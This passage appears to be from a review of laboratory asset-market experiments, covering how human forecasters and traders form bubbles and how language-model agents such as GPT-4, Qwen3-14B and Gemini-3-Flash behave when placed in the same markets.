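To see how people form such beliefs, Hommes and colleagues built a laboratory market in which participants only forecast. They reported a first series of experiments in *Coordination of Expectations in Asset Pricing Experiments* (2005) and a second in *Expectations and Bubbles in Asset Pricing Experiments* (2008). The market's rules follow in full because researchers have now put language models in the same market.

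Six people each advise a pension fund for 50 periods. The fund can earn 5% interest or buy a share that pays an average dividend of 3, so the share's fundamental value is 3/0.05, or 60. A computer turns each person's forecast into a purchase or sale, and the price is

pₜ = (f + 3 + ε)/1.05

where f is the average of the six forecasts of the next period's price and ε is a small random shock, which the 2008 version left out. Participants know the interest rate and the dividend, so they can work out that the share is worth 60. They don't know the equation, but they know that higher forecasts raise the price. Each forecast earns up to 50 cents, and nothing if it misses by 7 or more.

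If all six forecast 60, the price is 63/1.05, which is 60. But other price paths also make everyone's forecasts exactly right, apart from the shocks:

pₜ = 60 + 1.05ᵗ(p₀ − 60)

Economists call such a path a rational bubble. For example, if the price is 100 and everyone expects 102, a buyer gets a dividend of 3 and a gain of 2, the same 5% the fund could earn as interest. The price then has to rise to 104.1 in the following period, with the excess over value growing by 5% each time. Standard theory rules these paths out because traders would realize that the growth can't last forever, and so would never let it begin.

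The 2005 experiment capped forecasts at 100. The 2008 version raised the cap to 1,000, and five of its six markets formed large bubbles. *Evolutionary Selection of Individual Expectations and Aggregate Outcomes in Asset Pricing Experiments* (Anufriev and Hommes, 2012) describes one in which the price climbed for more than 25 periods to nearly 1,000 and then crashed almost to zero. These bubbles grew too fast to be rational bubbles, since a rational bubble that starts at 80 takes 79 periods to reach 1,000 and these markets lasted only 50. The 2008 paper attributes them to trend chasing. However, all the participants were new to this market, and experience can change how people behave.

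If all six participants forecast 200, the price is about 193. If one of them recognizes the bubble and forecasts 60 instead, the average forecast falls to 176.7 and the price to about 171, which closes only a sixth of the gap between the original price and 60. The forecast of 60 misses by more than 100, so it earns nothing, and the dissenter will keep earning nothing until the bubble ends.

The dissenter does make things harder for the other five. For the price to match their forecast of 200 next period, six people would have to raise their forecasts to 207, but five would have to raise theirs to 236. That would slow a cautious group, though people extrapolating a steep trend might raise their forecasts that far anyway.

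One participant in 2005 was in a similar position, in an underpriced market. This person forecast exactly 60 for the first four periods, but most of the others forecast less, so the price was well below 60. The participant then stopped forecasting 60 and began to follow the trend.

This is a limited test of Friedman's argument, because participants are paid for accurate forecasts rather than profitable trades. They can't profit from being right about value in the end or put more money behind beliefs they are sure of. But this design isn't the only cause of the bubbles, since large ones still formed when Bao, Hommes and Makarewicz let participants choose how much to buy and paid them for the results of their trades.

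### The same error under opposite feedback

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, changed the market while leaving the task the same. Thirteen groups of six people each forecast the next price in one of two markets. Oliver Kirchkamp, in a discussion of the paper, gives the two pricing rules, leaving aside small shocks, as

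p = (20/21)(3 + f) for positive feedback

p = (20/21)(123 − f) for negative feedback

Both markets have an equilibrium price of 60. When the average forecast rises by 1, the price falls by about 0.95 in the market with negative feedback and rises by about 0.95 in the one with positive feedback. The price quickly converged to 60 with negative feedback, but with positive feedback it tended to fluctuate widely and stay away from 60 for long periods.

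The arithmetic of forecasting errors suggests why. Suppose that five people forecast 70 and one forecasts 60:

| Feedback | Price | Error of the five | Error of the one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67.9 | 2.1 | 7.9 |
| Negative | 52.1 | 17.9 | 7.9 |

The dissenter's error is the same in both markets, but with positive feedback the majority is nearly right, so a dissenter can earn more by joining it. With negative feedback the majority is badly wrong, and its members can earn more by moving toward the dissenter. Adopting whichever forecast has been accurate therefore leads people away from 60 in the first market and toward it in the second.

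Negative feedback doesn't guarantee stability, though. Brock and Hommes's farmers and the drivers choosing between two roads also face it, and both groups can overshoot further and further. Stability also depends on how strong the response is. If all the farmers use the free forecast, an error in it produces a price error 2.7 times as large, compared with 0.95 times in the laboratory. The experiment therefore shows that people settle down under mild negative feedback, but not what they would do under strong negative feedback.

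### Four rules of thumb

Anufriev and Hommes looked at how the individual participants had made their forecasts. For 63 of the 84 people in the 2005 experiment, a simple formula using the last price, the last price change and the person's own previous forecast described their behavior well. From these formulas, Anufriev and Hommes chose four typical rules:

- Adaptive: 0.65 times the last price plus 0.35 times one's own previous forecast.
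- Weak trend: the last price plus 0.4 times the last price change.
- Strong trend: the last price plus 1.3 times the last price change.
- Anchoring and adjustment: halfway between the last price and the average of all past prices, plus the last price change.

The price would return to 60 if everyone used the adaptive or the weak trend rule, but it would swing more and more widely if everyone used the strong trend rule. By the price equation, the swings grow when a trend rule extrapolates more than 1.05 times the last price change.

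No single rule can explain why seven groups with the same setup in 2005 had different outcomes. The price converged slowly to 60 in two groups, oscillated to the end in two, and oscillated less and less in two. In the seventh, it swung moderately at first and then settled below 60. Anufriev and Hommes therefore let simulated participants switch among the four rules. The share using each rule follows the same kind of formula as the farmers' shares, but the measure of success is forecasting accuracy, with recent periods counting most, and only 10% of participants reconsider their rule in any period. Some real participants were at least as slow to change. One extrapolated steeply for nearly the whole session, despite very large errors every time the price turned.

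The next table gives the average squared error of several models in predicting the next price. The switching model uses the same settings in every market.

| Market | Everyone forecasts 60 | Best single rule | Four rules, fixed shares | Four rules with switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow convergence | 10.8 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Lasting oscillation | 9.3 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Fading oscillation | 301 | 66 | 68 | 41 |
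| Large bubble (2008) | 138,314 | 2,909 | 7,460 | 2,931 |

The rational expectations forecast of 60 is by far the worst description of every market. The best single rule does about as well as the switching model in the bubble market and better in the converging market, but the best rule differs between markets, and nobody could have known in advance which it would be. When Anufriev and Hommes tuned the switching model to each market, it did better than any single rule in 19 of the 20 markets.

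In the simulation of the bubble, the strong trend rule's share rises above 90% by around period 25. As with the trend rules in the Santa Fe market, its popularity makes it accurate, which attracts more followers. Once forecasts reach the limit of 1,000, the trend can't continue, and the rule quickly loses its followers. In the converging markets, the adaptive rule gains followers in the same self-confirming way. Early prices, which depend partly on chance, can determine which rule takes the lead.

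The good fit is weaker evidence than it looks because the four rules came from some of the same people whose behavior they are meant to explain, and because predicting one period ahead from the actual prices is much easier than predicting the whole path. When Anufriev and Hommes simulated all 50 periods in advance, they could reproduce the type of pattern but had trouble matching the size and timing of the swings. They also tested the switching model on the last few periods of each market, which they had held back, and it usually beat a standard statistical forecast based on the last two prices.

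These results support the idea that successful rules reinforce themselves, but they don't show that faster switching destabilizes a market. The best-fitting intensity of choice was 10 in the converging market above, 0.13 in the one with fading oscillations and 0.92 in the bubble. These values are also hard to compare because the model measures success by squared errors, which makes a given intensity produce much sharper switching in a volatile market than in a calm one.

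### A hundred forecasters

In a group of six, one person can move the price. The price in one of the 2005 markets dropped suddenly when a participant who had been forecasting about 55 entered 5.25, probably meaning 55.25. The bubbles may therefore have come from a few unusual individuals whose influence would disappear in a larger group.

Hommes, Kopányi-Peuker and Sonnemans (2019), in *Bubbles, crashes and information contagion in large-group asset market experiments*, linked laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia to create six markets of 92 to 104 people each, and also ran 13 markets of six people. The share was worth 66 in every market, and forecasts could go up to 1,000.

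| Outcome | Groups of 6 | Groups of 92–104 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, or small oscillations | 5 | 3 |
| Moderate bubble, peaking at about 3–4 times value | 6 | 1 |
| Very large bubble, peaking at over 10 times value | 2 | 2 |

Large groups can produce large bubbles, but six markets are too few to tell whether they do so more or less often than small groups. An earlier experiment with groups of 21 to 32 people produced large bubbles in six of seven markets, and these bubbles formed faster than those in the 2008 experiment with groups of six.

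A larger group helps if people's mistakes are independent, because the mistakes cancel out in the average. This happened in the two calmest large markets, where differences between forecasters accounted for 98–99% of the total squared error. In the two with very large bubbles, 59% and 67% of the squared error was common to the whole group, so adding people would not have removed it. A dissenter also has less effect on the price in a larger group. Among 100 people, one forecast of 60 against 99 forecasts of 200 lowers the price by only 1.3.

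This experiment also tested whether warnings help. Whenever the price was more than three times the share's value, each participant had a 25% chance of seeing the message "Experts say the stock market is overvalued." When the first warning appeared in a market, those who saw it raised their forecasts by 13 on average, compared with 50 for those who didn't. So the warned participants still expected the price to rise, but by less. The difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.075), and it wasn't significant in later bubbles.

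The warnings may have stopped some bubbles. Of the eight small groups that received them, only two went on to have very large bubbles. In the 2008 experiment, which had no warnings, all six markets reached prices that would have triggered one, and five had very large bubbles. This comparison is suggestive at best, because it involves few markets and the two experiments differed in other ways. Of the three large groups that received warnings, two still had very large bubbles.

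### When adapting steadies the price

Participants in all these markets adapted, mostly by switching to forecasting rules that had recently been accurate. This steadies the price only if forecasts become inaccurate when the price is far from fundamental value. That happens under mild negative feedback, but in the share market, when participants make the same mistaken forecast, the price ends up close to what they predicted.

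A longer horizon makes such mistakes more visible. Someone who buys the share to hold for 20 periods collects 20 dividends before selling, so the final price matters less. If everyone forecasts a price of 200 in 20 periods, today's price is 60 + 140/1.05²⁰, or about 113. If they forecast 200 for the next period, it is about 193. In the laboratory, prices converge toward value when even a modest fraction of participants must forecast far ahead. These participants also disagree more among themselves, which keeps the group from settling on the same wrong price.

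An agent that doesn't adapt can also steady a market. In ten of the fourteen 2005 markets, a programmed trader always forecast the fundamental value, and its weight in the average forecast grew with the mispricing. The weight was 10% when the price was off by 20 and 18% when it was off by 40. In the seven of these markets where the share was worth 60, the swings were smaller than without the program, though the price converged smoothly in only two. In the other three, where the share was worth 40, the swings were still large.

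The program's weight never went above 25%, because prices could not get far enough from fundamental value. If the same formula had applied in the 2008 experiment, the program's weight would have been 50% at a price of 200. With that weight, and all six people forecasting 200, the price would have been about 126 instead of 193.

A human dissenter loses money during a bubble and so has good reason to give up. The arbitrageurs in Shleifer and Vishny's model lose clients when a mispricing widens. This program had neither problem, because the experimenters fixed its forecast and its influence in advance. An owner who kept switching to whichever forecasting software had recently been most accurate would discard such a program early in the bubble.

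## Trading experiments and what experience teaches

Participants who were paid for accurate forecasts could not profit from knowing that the price was too high. When people trade with one another, someone who knows what an asset is worth can profit by selling it to those who overpay.

### An asset that loses value on schedule

Smith, Suchanek and Williams (1988), in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets*, designed the market that most of these experiments copy. Participants start with cash and some units of an asset, and trade for 15 periods. After each period, every unit pays a dividend drawn at random from a distribution that everyone knows. After the last dividend, the asset is worthless.

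*Nonspeculative Bubbles Revisited* (Tucker and Xu, 2024) used a typical version, with dividends of 0, 8, 28 or 60 francs (the laboratory's currency), all equally likely. The average dividend is 24 francs, so over 15 periods a unit is worth 15 × 24 = 360 francs at the start and loses 24 francs each period.

| Period | Dividends left | Fundamental value | Most a unit could still pay |
|---|---|---|---|
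| 1 | 15 | 360 | 900 |
| 6 | 10 | 240 | 600 |
| 11 | 5 | 120 | 300 |
| 15 | 1 | 24 | 60 |

Bubbles formed in 14 of Smith and colleagues' 22 experiments, even though nobody had private information and everyone knew when the asset would expire. Their analysis supported the idea that price changes depended on the previous period's bids and offers. When these had balanced, the price fell by about one average dividend, as the asset's value did. When bids had outnumbered offers, the price fell by less or rose.

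Tucker and Xu ran five markets with the dividends above. In the median market, the price differed from the asset's value by an average of about 154 francs, or 80% of the asset's average value, and each unit changed hands more than four times. In the last third of the session, the average price was higher than the most a unit could still pay in dividends. Anyone who bought at such a price was either making a mistake or hoping to resell.

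### Veterans and newcomers

Smith and colleagues found that bubbles became less common as traders gained experience. According to *Learning in Speculative Bubbles* (Hong, Moinas and Pouget, 2018), King and colleagues concluded in a 1993 follow-up that it took three repetitions to eliminate bubbles.

The finding that experience reduces bubbles has held up better than most in the field. Huber, Holzmeister and colleagues (2025), in *Do Experimental Asset Market Results Replicate?*, retested 17 results from four prominent studies, using 166 new markets and 1,544 participants. Only three of the 14 originally statistically significant results replicated, and the new effects averaged 2.9% of the original size. But the replications did confirm the effect of experience.

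In *Bubbles and Experience*, Dufwenberg, Lindqvist and Moore (2005) had groups of six people trade for three rounds, then replaced two or four members of each group with novices for a fourth. Bubbles were substantially smaller even when only two experienced traders remained. This is some of the best evidence that adaptive agents dampen instability, because it suggests that they can do so even as a minority of the market.

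However, the effect of newcomers depends on when they arrive. In Dufwenberg and colleagues' experiment, the veterans had traded together for three rounds before any newcomers joined. A later study, *Bubbles and Experience: An Experiment with a Steady Inflow of New Traders*, added newcomers each time the market was repeated, making up either one-third or two-thirds of the traders. Bubbles had not shrunk significantly by the third repetition.

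Hussam, Porter and Smith (2008), in *Thar She Blows*, kept traders who had already learned to price the asset but changed the market, giving them much more cash and making the dividends more variable. Bubbles returned, but in other groups that traded under these harder conditions from the beginning, they were rare by the third session. Hussam and colleagues concluded that experience eliminates bubbles only if the environment stays much the same. The veterans seem to have learned how one market behaves, and that knowledge became outdated when the market changed, as happened to the rules of the traders whom Arthur and colleagues removed from the Santa Fe market and later put back.

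Professional experience has similarly mixed effects. In *Bubbles and Financial Professionals*, Weitzel, Huber and colleagues ran 116 markets with 412 finance professionals and 502 students. Professionals priced the asset better than students, but they still produced bubbles when the market started with a lot of cash or when more flowed in. Bubbles also occurred when the two groups traded together, but the professionals had a steadying influence.

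### Bubbles that survive repetition

In *Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles*, Kopányi-Peuker and Weber (2018) put 49 groups of six people through the same market three times. In 25 groups, participants traded with one another. In the other 24, they only forecast the price, and a computer traded for them. The share paid 0 or 10 each period, 5 on average, and cash earned 4% interest, so the share was always worth 5/0.04, or 125. Participants knew each round would last 25 to 40 periods, but not exactly when it would end. At the end of each round in the trading groups, the experimenters bought back every share for 125. Some groups learned this figure before they began, some after the first round and some only after the experiment.

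The table shows the average price in each round:

| Task | When participants learned the value | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | After the experiment | 705 | 717 | 684 |
| Trading | After round 1 | 552 | 564 | 448 |
| Trading | Before round 1 | 583 | 540 | 500 |
| Forecasting | After the experiment | 376 | 459 | 441 |
| Forecasting | After round 1 | 471 | 440 | 478 |
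| Forecasting | Before round 1 | 475 | 481 | 474 |

Kopányi-Peuker and Weber counted a round as a bubble if its average price was at least twice the value. All 25 trading groups had a bubble in the first round, 22 in the second and 20 in the third. Among the 24 forecasting groups, the number with a bubble rose from 21 in the first round to 24 in the second and third. The traders who knew the value from the start improved a little, but at that rate their average price would have taken about ten rounds to fall below twice the value.

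Participants did learn something, since bubbles formed earlier in later rounds. Among forecasters who knew the value from the start, prices in the first half of round 1 averaged 70% of the average for the whole round. By round 3 the figure was 138%. Participants seem to have expected another boom after seeing the first, and started it sooner.

In this market, unlike Smith and colleagues', the asset's value doesn't fall, and there is no known final period in which everyone can see that it is about to become worthless. Traders also had far more cash. Each started with 5,500 in cash and three shares worth 375 in total, a ratio of nearly 15 to 1, compared with 2.8 to 1 in Tucker and Xu's market. Kopányi-Peuker and Weber at first suspected that the long and uncertain horizon was responsible for the bubbles. But in a later summary of the published study, they write that experience removes bubbles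 only when cash is scarce enough to keep people from buying at inflated prices.

If that is right, experienced traders in the classic market behave well partly because they run short of money. When cash is plentiful, as it was here, anyone trying to bring the price down runs out of shares long before the buyers run out of money. A trader who knew that a share was worth 125 could make a good profit by selling three shares at 500, but would then have none left to sell, and the other five traders could keep trading at 500.

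### Confusion or doubt about others

A trader might pay too much for an asset because they misunderstand what it is worth, or because they think others might pay even more. An intelligent agent would presumably avoid the misunderstanding, but it might be better than most traders at exploiting people who don't.

In *Nonspeculative Bubbles in Experimental Asset Markets* (2001), Lei, Noussair and Plott tried to separate the two explanations by making resale impossible. Some participants could only buy and the others could only sell, so a buyer could earn nothing from a unit except its dividends. Bubbles still formed, which suggested that traders were confused. They ran only three markets, so Tucker and Xu ran nine more. Prices were again far above value, and in 44% of purchases the buyer was certain to lose money because the price was higher than the most a unit could still pay in dividends.

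Lei and colleagues also thought people might trade because they had nothing else to do. When Tucker and Xu opened a second market alongside an ordinary asset market, the median number of times each unit changed hands dropped from 4.2 to 1.8, but the asset was about as overpriced as before. Boredom may therefore explain some of the trading, but not the bubbles.

Tucker and Xu still doubt that confusion causes ordinary bubbles. Banning resale gives all the units to one side and all the cash to the other, and each sale takes a unit out of circulation for good. By the last period, the ratio of cash to the value of the remaining units was more than four times as high as in their other markets. Such a shortage of units could push up prices, but it doesn't explain why someone would buy a unit certain to return less than it cost, so at least some buyers must have been confused.

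In *Motivations to speculate are the driving forces in experimental asset market bubbles* (Tucker and Xu, 2024), participants could resell units, but a 100% tax applied to any gain over the lowest price they had paid for one. For example, a trader who had bought units at 300 and 400 and then sold one at 450 would owe 150. The tax didn't apply to dividends or to units that traders received at the start. It didn't stop anyone from overpaying by mistake, yet it effectively eliminated bubbles in nine markets. A general dislike of taxes probably isn't the reason, since an earlier experiment found that a 50% tax on gains had no effect, possibly because it still left speculators half of their profit.

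These results are compatible if confused buyers make speculation profitable and speculators then add to the demand. Speculators need confused buyers to sell to at a high price, but the confused buyers' demand is apparently too weak to sustain a bubble on its own, at least when units aren't scarce.

Training experiments also suggest that bubbles arise partly because traders doubt that others understand the asset. In several studies, researchers found that bubbles shrink when participants are carefully taught how the asset's value declines, and took this as evidence that confusion causes bubbles. But people trained together also learn that the others understand the asset. In *To See Is to Believe* (2014), Cheung, Hedegaard and Palan separated the two effects by training everyone but telling only some groups that everyone had been trained. This knowledge reduced mispricing beyond the effect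 of the training.

Akiyama, Hanaki and Ishikawa measured confusion and strategic uncertainty more directly in *It Is Not Just Confusion!* (2017). They asked people to forecast prices in a market with either five other people or five computer traders they knew to be rational. With the computer traders, participants had no reason to doubt the others' rationality, so any remaining error had to come from their own confusion. By this measure, confusion and strategic uncertainty contributed about equally to the median error in people's initial forecasts. Strategic uncertainty had a larger effect on people with a perfect score on a short test of reflective thinking, and no significant effect on those with low scores.

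### Markets of clever people

*Cognitive Bubbles* (2018) is probably the closest human test of whether intelligence removes bubbles. Bosch-Rosa, Meissner and Bosch-Domènech gave people a series of reasoning tests and then set up separate markets for high and low scorers. The usual bubble and crash appeared only in the low scorers' markets.

This result strongly supports the optimistic side, but it comes from a market in which everyone reasons well, so a capable trader has no confused buyers to exploit. In a real market, capable agents are more likely to trade alongside people and programs of all kinds, and the evidence from mixed groups is less favorable. In Tucker and Xu's experiments, high scorers bid more cautiously than low scorers only under the 100% tax, when they could not profit by reselling. Hong and colleagues cite a finding by De Martino and others that people who are better at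 inferring others' intentions are more likely to speculate in a bubble.

Kopányi-Peuker and Weber reached a similar conclusion. Their experimental prices fit a model in which some participants follow trends, others respond optimally to the trend followers, and others respond to that second group. The more of these sophisticated participants there are, and the more steps ahead they think, the faster bubbles form. This evidence is less direct than Bosch-Rosa and colleagues' because Kopányi-Peuker and Weber inferred sophistication from a model instead of sorting participants by it. Still, the result matches what De Long and colleagues predicted about speculators who buy ahead of trend followers.

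Veterans did steady mixed markets in Dufwenberg and colleagues' experiment, and professionals did in Weitzel and colleagues', possibly because traders knew which period would be the last. A veteran of the 15-period market has seen the price collapse before the end and knows roughly when to sell. If a few veterans sell early, newcomers could lose hope of reselling at a higher price. Veterans of a market with no fixed end have less idea when to sell.

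### The bubble game

Moinas and Pouget reduced the decision to speculate to a single choice in *The Bubble Game* (2013). Three people are offered, in turn, an asset that everyone knows is worthless. Each price is ten times the one before. The players don't know their position, but the price gives them a clue. Each player puts in 1 unit of money, and an outside financier pays the rest and takes a proportional share of the proceeds. A buyer who resells gains 9, and one who can't loses 1.

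The first price has a 1/2 chance of being 1, a 1/4 chance of being 10, and so on. A player offered the asset at 1 must therefore be first. If the first price could have been 100 or more, a player offered the asset at 100 could be in any position and has a 3/7 chance of not being last. Buying at 100 is profitable on average if the next player would buy with a probability above 23%, so a player who understands that the asset is worthless could still reasonably buy it.

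If the first price has an upper limit, however, no bubble should form among players who all know one another to be rational. With a limit of 10,000, the highest possible price is 1,000,000. A player offered that price knows that nobody comes next, and refuses. A player offered 100,000 can work this out and also refuses. The same reasoning continues down to a price of 1, where it takes six steps. With a limit of 1, the reasoning takes at most two steps.

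Hong and colleagues had 132 students play the game for 10 or 20 rounds, with different partners from round to round. When the limit was 1 and students played 10 rounds, the share of markets where no bubble started rose from 30% in the first round to 80% in the tenth. When the limit was 10,000, bubbles were still very common after 20 rounds. Players became more likely to buy at prices of 10, 100 and 1,000, and after the first round everyone offered the asset at 1 bought it.

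Hong and colleagues explained this with a model of players who repeat whatever has been profitable. In 1,000 simulated trials of 1,000 rounds each, players speculated more at first, although the model implies that they eventually stop. The early rise is unsurprising because when all three players buy, two gain 9 and the third loses 1, so most learn that buying is profitable. Players offered the highest price lose every time they buy, so they should be the first to stop. Players one price below then start losing too, and refusal can spread down to lower prices. This takes much longer with six steps than with two, and players at the lower prices keep learning to speculate until refusal reaches them.

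## Language models in experimental asset markets

People playing the bubble game learn to stop buying only after losing money, and this learning spreads slowly. A language-model agent, a large language model that reads a description of its situation and returns a decision each round, might not need to lose money first. Its training text probably includes finance textbooks and accounts of past bubbles, and it can calculate an asset's value from the instructions. To test whether this is enough to replace experience, researchers have put language models in markets that economists designed for people.

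### Calmer than people

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran markets for a share that pays 0.4 or 1 each period, 0.7 on average. Cash earns 5% interest, and the experimenters buy back every share for 14 after 30 periods, so the share is always worth 0.7/0.05, or 14. Each AI market had 20 copies of one model, each instructed to maximize its own profit. They also ran 19 markets with people. The table gives the square root of the average squared gap between price and value.

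| Traders | Typical gap from 14 | Price pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Close to value |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | Close to value |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | Well below value, then a recovery |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | Small bubble and crash |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | Bubble and crash |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | Steady rise with no crash |
| People (average price) | 20.7 | Large bubble |

All six models kept the price much closer to value than people did. Henning and colleagues then put four copies of each model in the same market and ran that market three times. The price stayed near value in two runs, and the third had a bubble with a lower peak than the human average.

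Agents gained little from knowing the share's value in these mixed markets. Average final wealth ranged from 669 for Grok-2 to 690 for Mistral Large, and an agent that never traded would have averaged about 674. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which had priced the share best in their own markets, came third and fifth, so an owner who chose the most profitable agent would have picked neither.

In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025), del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes tested early-2024 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Heemeijer and colleagues' two forecasting markets. With negative feedback, people reached the equilibrium price of 60 within about ten periods, GPT-4 in 10 to 15 and GPT-3.5 in about 25. With positive feedback, GPT-4 quickly settled slightly above 60, while GPT-3.5 produced large, slow swings. GPT-4 settled only if it could reread at least its last three answers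 and the reasons it gave for them. When it could reread only one, it failed to settle in either market, even though it still had all past prices.

In one GPT-3.5 market, the agents' adaptation built a bubble, and an apparently accidental forecast helped end it. The agents kept writing that the upward trend would continue. In period 39, one of them forecast 2.5 less than it had the period before, while writing that it expected the price "to rise further". Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the lower number to randomness in the model's output. It reduced the average of the six forecasts by only about 0.4, but growth had already slowed, and now the price stopped rising. The other agents eventually lowered their forecasts as the price fell.

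More recent models also steady prices when they can see what the asset is worth. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) had language models trade alongside noise traders and showed the models a share's value, which jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The price stayed closer to value when a larger proportion of the traders were language models. With no noise traders, the average gap between price and value was 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet's gap was the largest because it traded most cautiously on a given mispricing.

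This setup is close to the best case for stabilizing agents. They don't have to work out the share's value, and the other traders buy and sell at random, so there is no group of trend followers to join. The benefit disappeared when Ross and colleagues gave every agent the same false commentary about the value.

### Fifteen models in one market

In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) tested language models in a harder setting, the 2008 forecasting market where five of six groups of people had produced bubbles. The share is again worth 60, and each market lasts 50 periods. Forecasts can't exceed 1,000, but agents learn this only if they try to go higher. Under the price equation, this limit keeps the price below about 955.

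Saxena and colleagues ran this market with 15 models, each time with six copies of a single model. They counted a bubble whenever the price stayed above 300, five times the asset's value, for at least three periods. The table converts their measures of overpricing into prices for nine of the models and the human groups.

| Forecasters | Markets | Markets with a bubble | Average price | Average peak |
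|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 430 | 913 |
| OLMO-Think | 17 | 100% | 425 | 954 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 255 | 919 |
| People (2008) | 6 | 83% | 204 | 790 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 187 | 428 |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 145 | 810 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6 | 0% | 76 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 0% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0% | 61 | 61 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6 | 0% | 60 | 60 |

The 15 models fall into three groups. The first five in the table formed bubbles. Prices stayed at or very near 60 for GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash. The other seven models, including GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1, formed no bubbles but didn't behave as rational expectations predict either. Their prices wandered or settled at the wrong level, and for each of these models at least 79% of the agents made systematically biased forecasts.

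Bubbles among language models also had a different shape from human ones. With people, a bubble took 15.6 periods on average to reach its peak, and the price then fell to half the peak in 3.2 periods. With Qwen3-14B, the rise took 6.6 periods and the fall to half the peak took 8.6.

Saxena and colleagues compared these outcomes with the models' scores on tests of mathematics, science and programming. The bubbles came from models of middling capability that extrapolated strongly when shown a short series of rising prices. Their explanation is that weak models don't use more sophisticated extrapolation, such as projecting accelerating growth, while middling models do, and the most capable models calculate that the share is worth 60 and forecast that price.

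With only 15 models, another difference between them, such as their training data, could be responsible. A test on a single model, Qwen3-14B, gives firmer evidence. This model can be set to write out its reasoning before it answers. Bubbles formed in all 20 markets with the reasoning on and in none of the 40 with it off. Saxena and colleagues then left the reasoning off but told the agents to look for accelerating trends, and bubbles formed in 52% of 40 markets.

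More reasoning therefore destabilized this market, at least for this model, but it doesn't always have that effect. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) cites work by Cartea and others on language models in sequential bubble games, where greater reasoning effort made the models less likely to speculate, though some still did. Reasoning may help when agents use it to estimate what an asset is worth, and do harm when they use it to extrapolate the price trend.

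### Six different models together

Outside the laboratory, an agent is unlikely to trade only with copies of itself, so Saxena and colleagues built a market from six different models. In earlier markets with only copies of themselves, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think had formed bubbles every time, two other models had formed none but made biased forecasts, and Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini had stayed at or near 60. They ran the mixed market 50 times, changing only the random seed.

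| Outcome | Runs out of 50 |
|---|---|
| No bubble, price nearly steady | 15 |
| No bubble, but noticeable swings | 9 |
| Bubble, with turbulence mostly in the first half | 15 |
| Bubble, with turbulence mostly in the second half | 6 |
| Bubble, with turbulence throughout | 5 |

Bubbles formed in 26 runs, even though only two of the six models form them on their own. The six runs with late turbulence looked safe for the first 25 periods. These late bubbles may depend on randomness in the models' answers, since none appeared in 37 further runs with less random settings, though about half of those runs still had other bubbles.

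Whether this counts as amplification depends on the comparison. When four models that never form bubbles alone were combined with two that always do, the bubble rate was 52%, down from 100% for the two bubble-forming models and up from zero for the other four. Saxena and colleagues tried only one such mixture, so their result shows that a minority can start a bubble but not how large the minority has to be.

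The two calm models, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini, changed their behavior in these markets. If they had forecast 60 throughout, the price could not have risen above about 655, but in some runs it did. The six different models also made correlated errors, with about 41% of the squared forecasting error common to the whole group.

The same thing can happen on a much larger scale. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes TwinMarket, a simulation with up to 1,000 investor agents in which optimism spread from agent to agent until it produced self-fulfilling bubbles.

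### One strong forecaster among five trend followers

Saxena and colleagues put one of the calm models in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B to see how it would adapt. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini both began by forecasting 60, then switched to following the trend, as one human participant had done in 2005, since staying at 60 would have earned them nothing for most of the bubble.

GPT-5 Mini first based its forecasts on both the share's value and the trend, and only later relied on extrapolating the trend alone. Gemini-3-Flash quickly began to work out how the other agents were making their forecasts, and based its own on what it predicted they would forecast next.

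| Sixth agent | Its earnings per period | Earnings of each Qwen3-14B | Periods from start to peak | Periods from peak to half the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Another Qwen3-14B | – | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

Gemini-3-Flash earned far more than the agents around it, while GPT-5 Mini earned less than those around it. Saxena and colleagues conclude that Gemini-3-Flash made the market more volatile by pursuing its own earnings and that GPT-5 Mini made it less volatile. This matches the theory of De Long and colleagues, in which speculators profit by anticipating trend followers and make the price swing more.

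The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the earnings gap suggests. All of these markets had bubbles, including those with GPT-5 Mini. A single agent had little chance of preventing one. If it had kept forecasting 60 while the other five forecast 1,000, the price would still have reached about 806.

Here, "amplify" refers to the speed and shape of the bubbles. Saxena and colleagues don't report average peaks for these markets, but higher peaks were hardly possible, because six copies of Qwen3-14B already reached 919 on average in a market where prices can't exceed 955. With Gemini-3-Flash in place of a sixth Qwen3-14B, the rise was only half a period shorter. The fall differed more, taking about a third less time.

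Comparing the bubbles by duration gives the opposite result. The rise and fall together lasted 12 periods in the market with Gemini-3-Flash, the most profitable agent, about 15 with six copies of Qwen3-14B, and about 18 with GPT-5 Mini, the agent that slowed the rise. A fund that has borrowed to hold the share would probably prefer the slow decline, which gives it time to sell, but someone who relies on the price to judge what the share is worth would prefer a shorter bubble.

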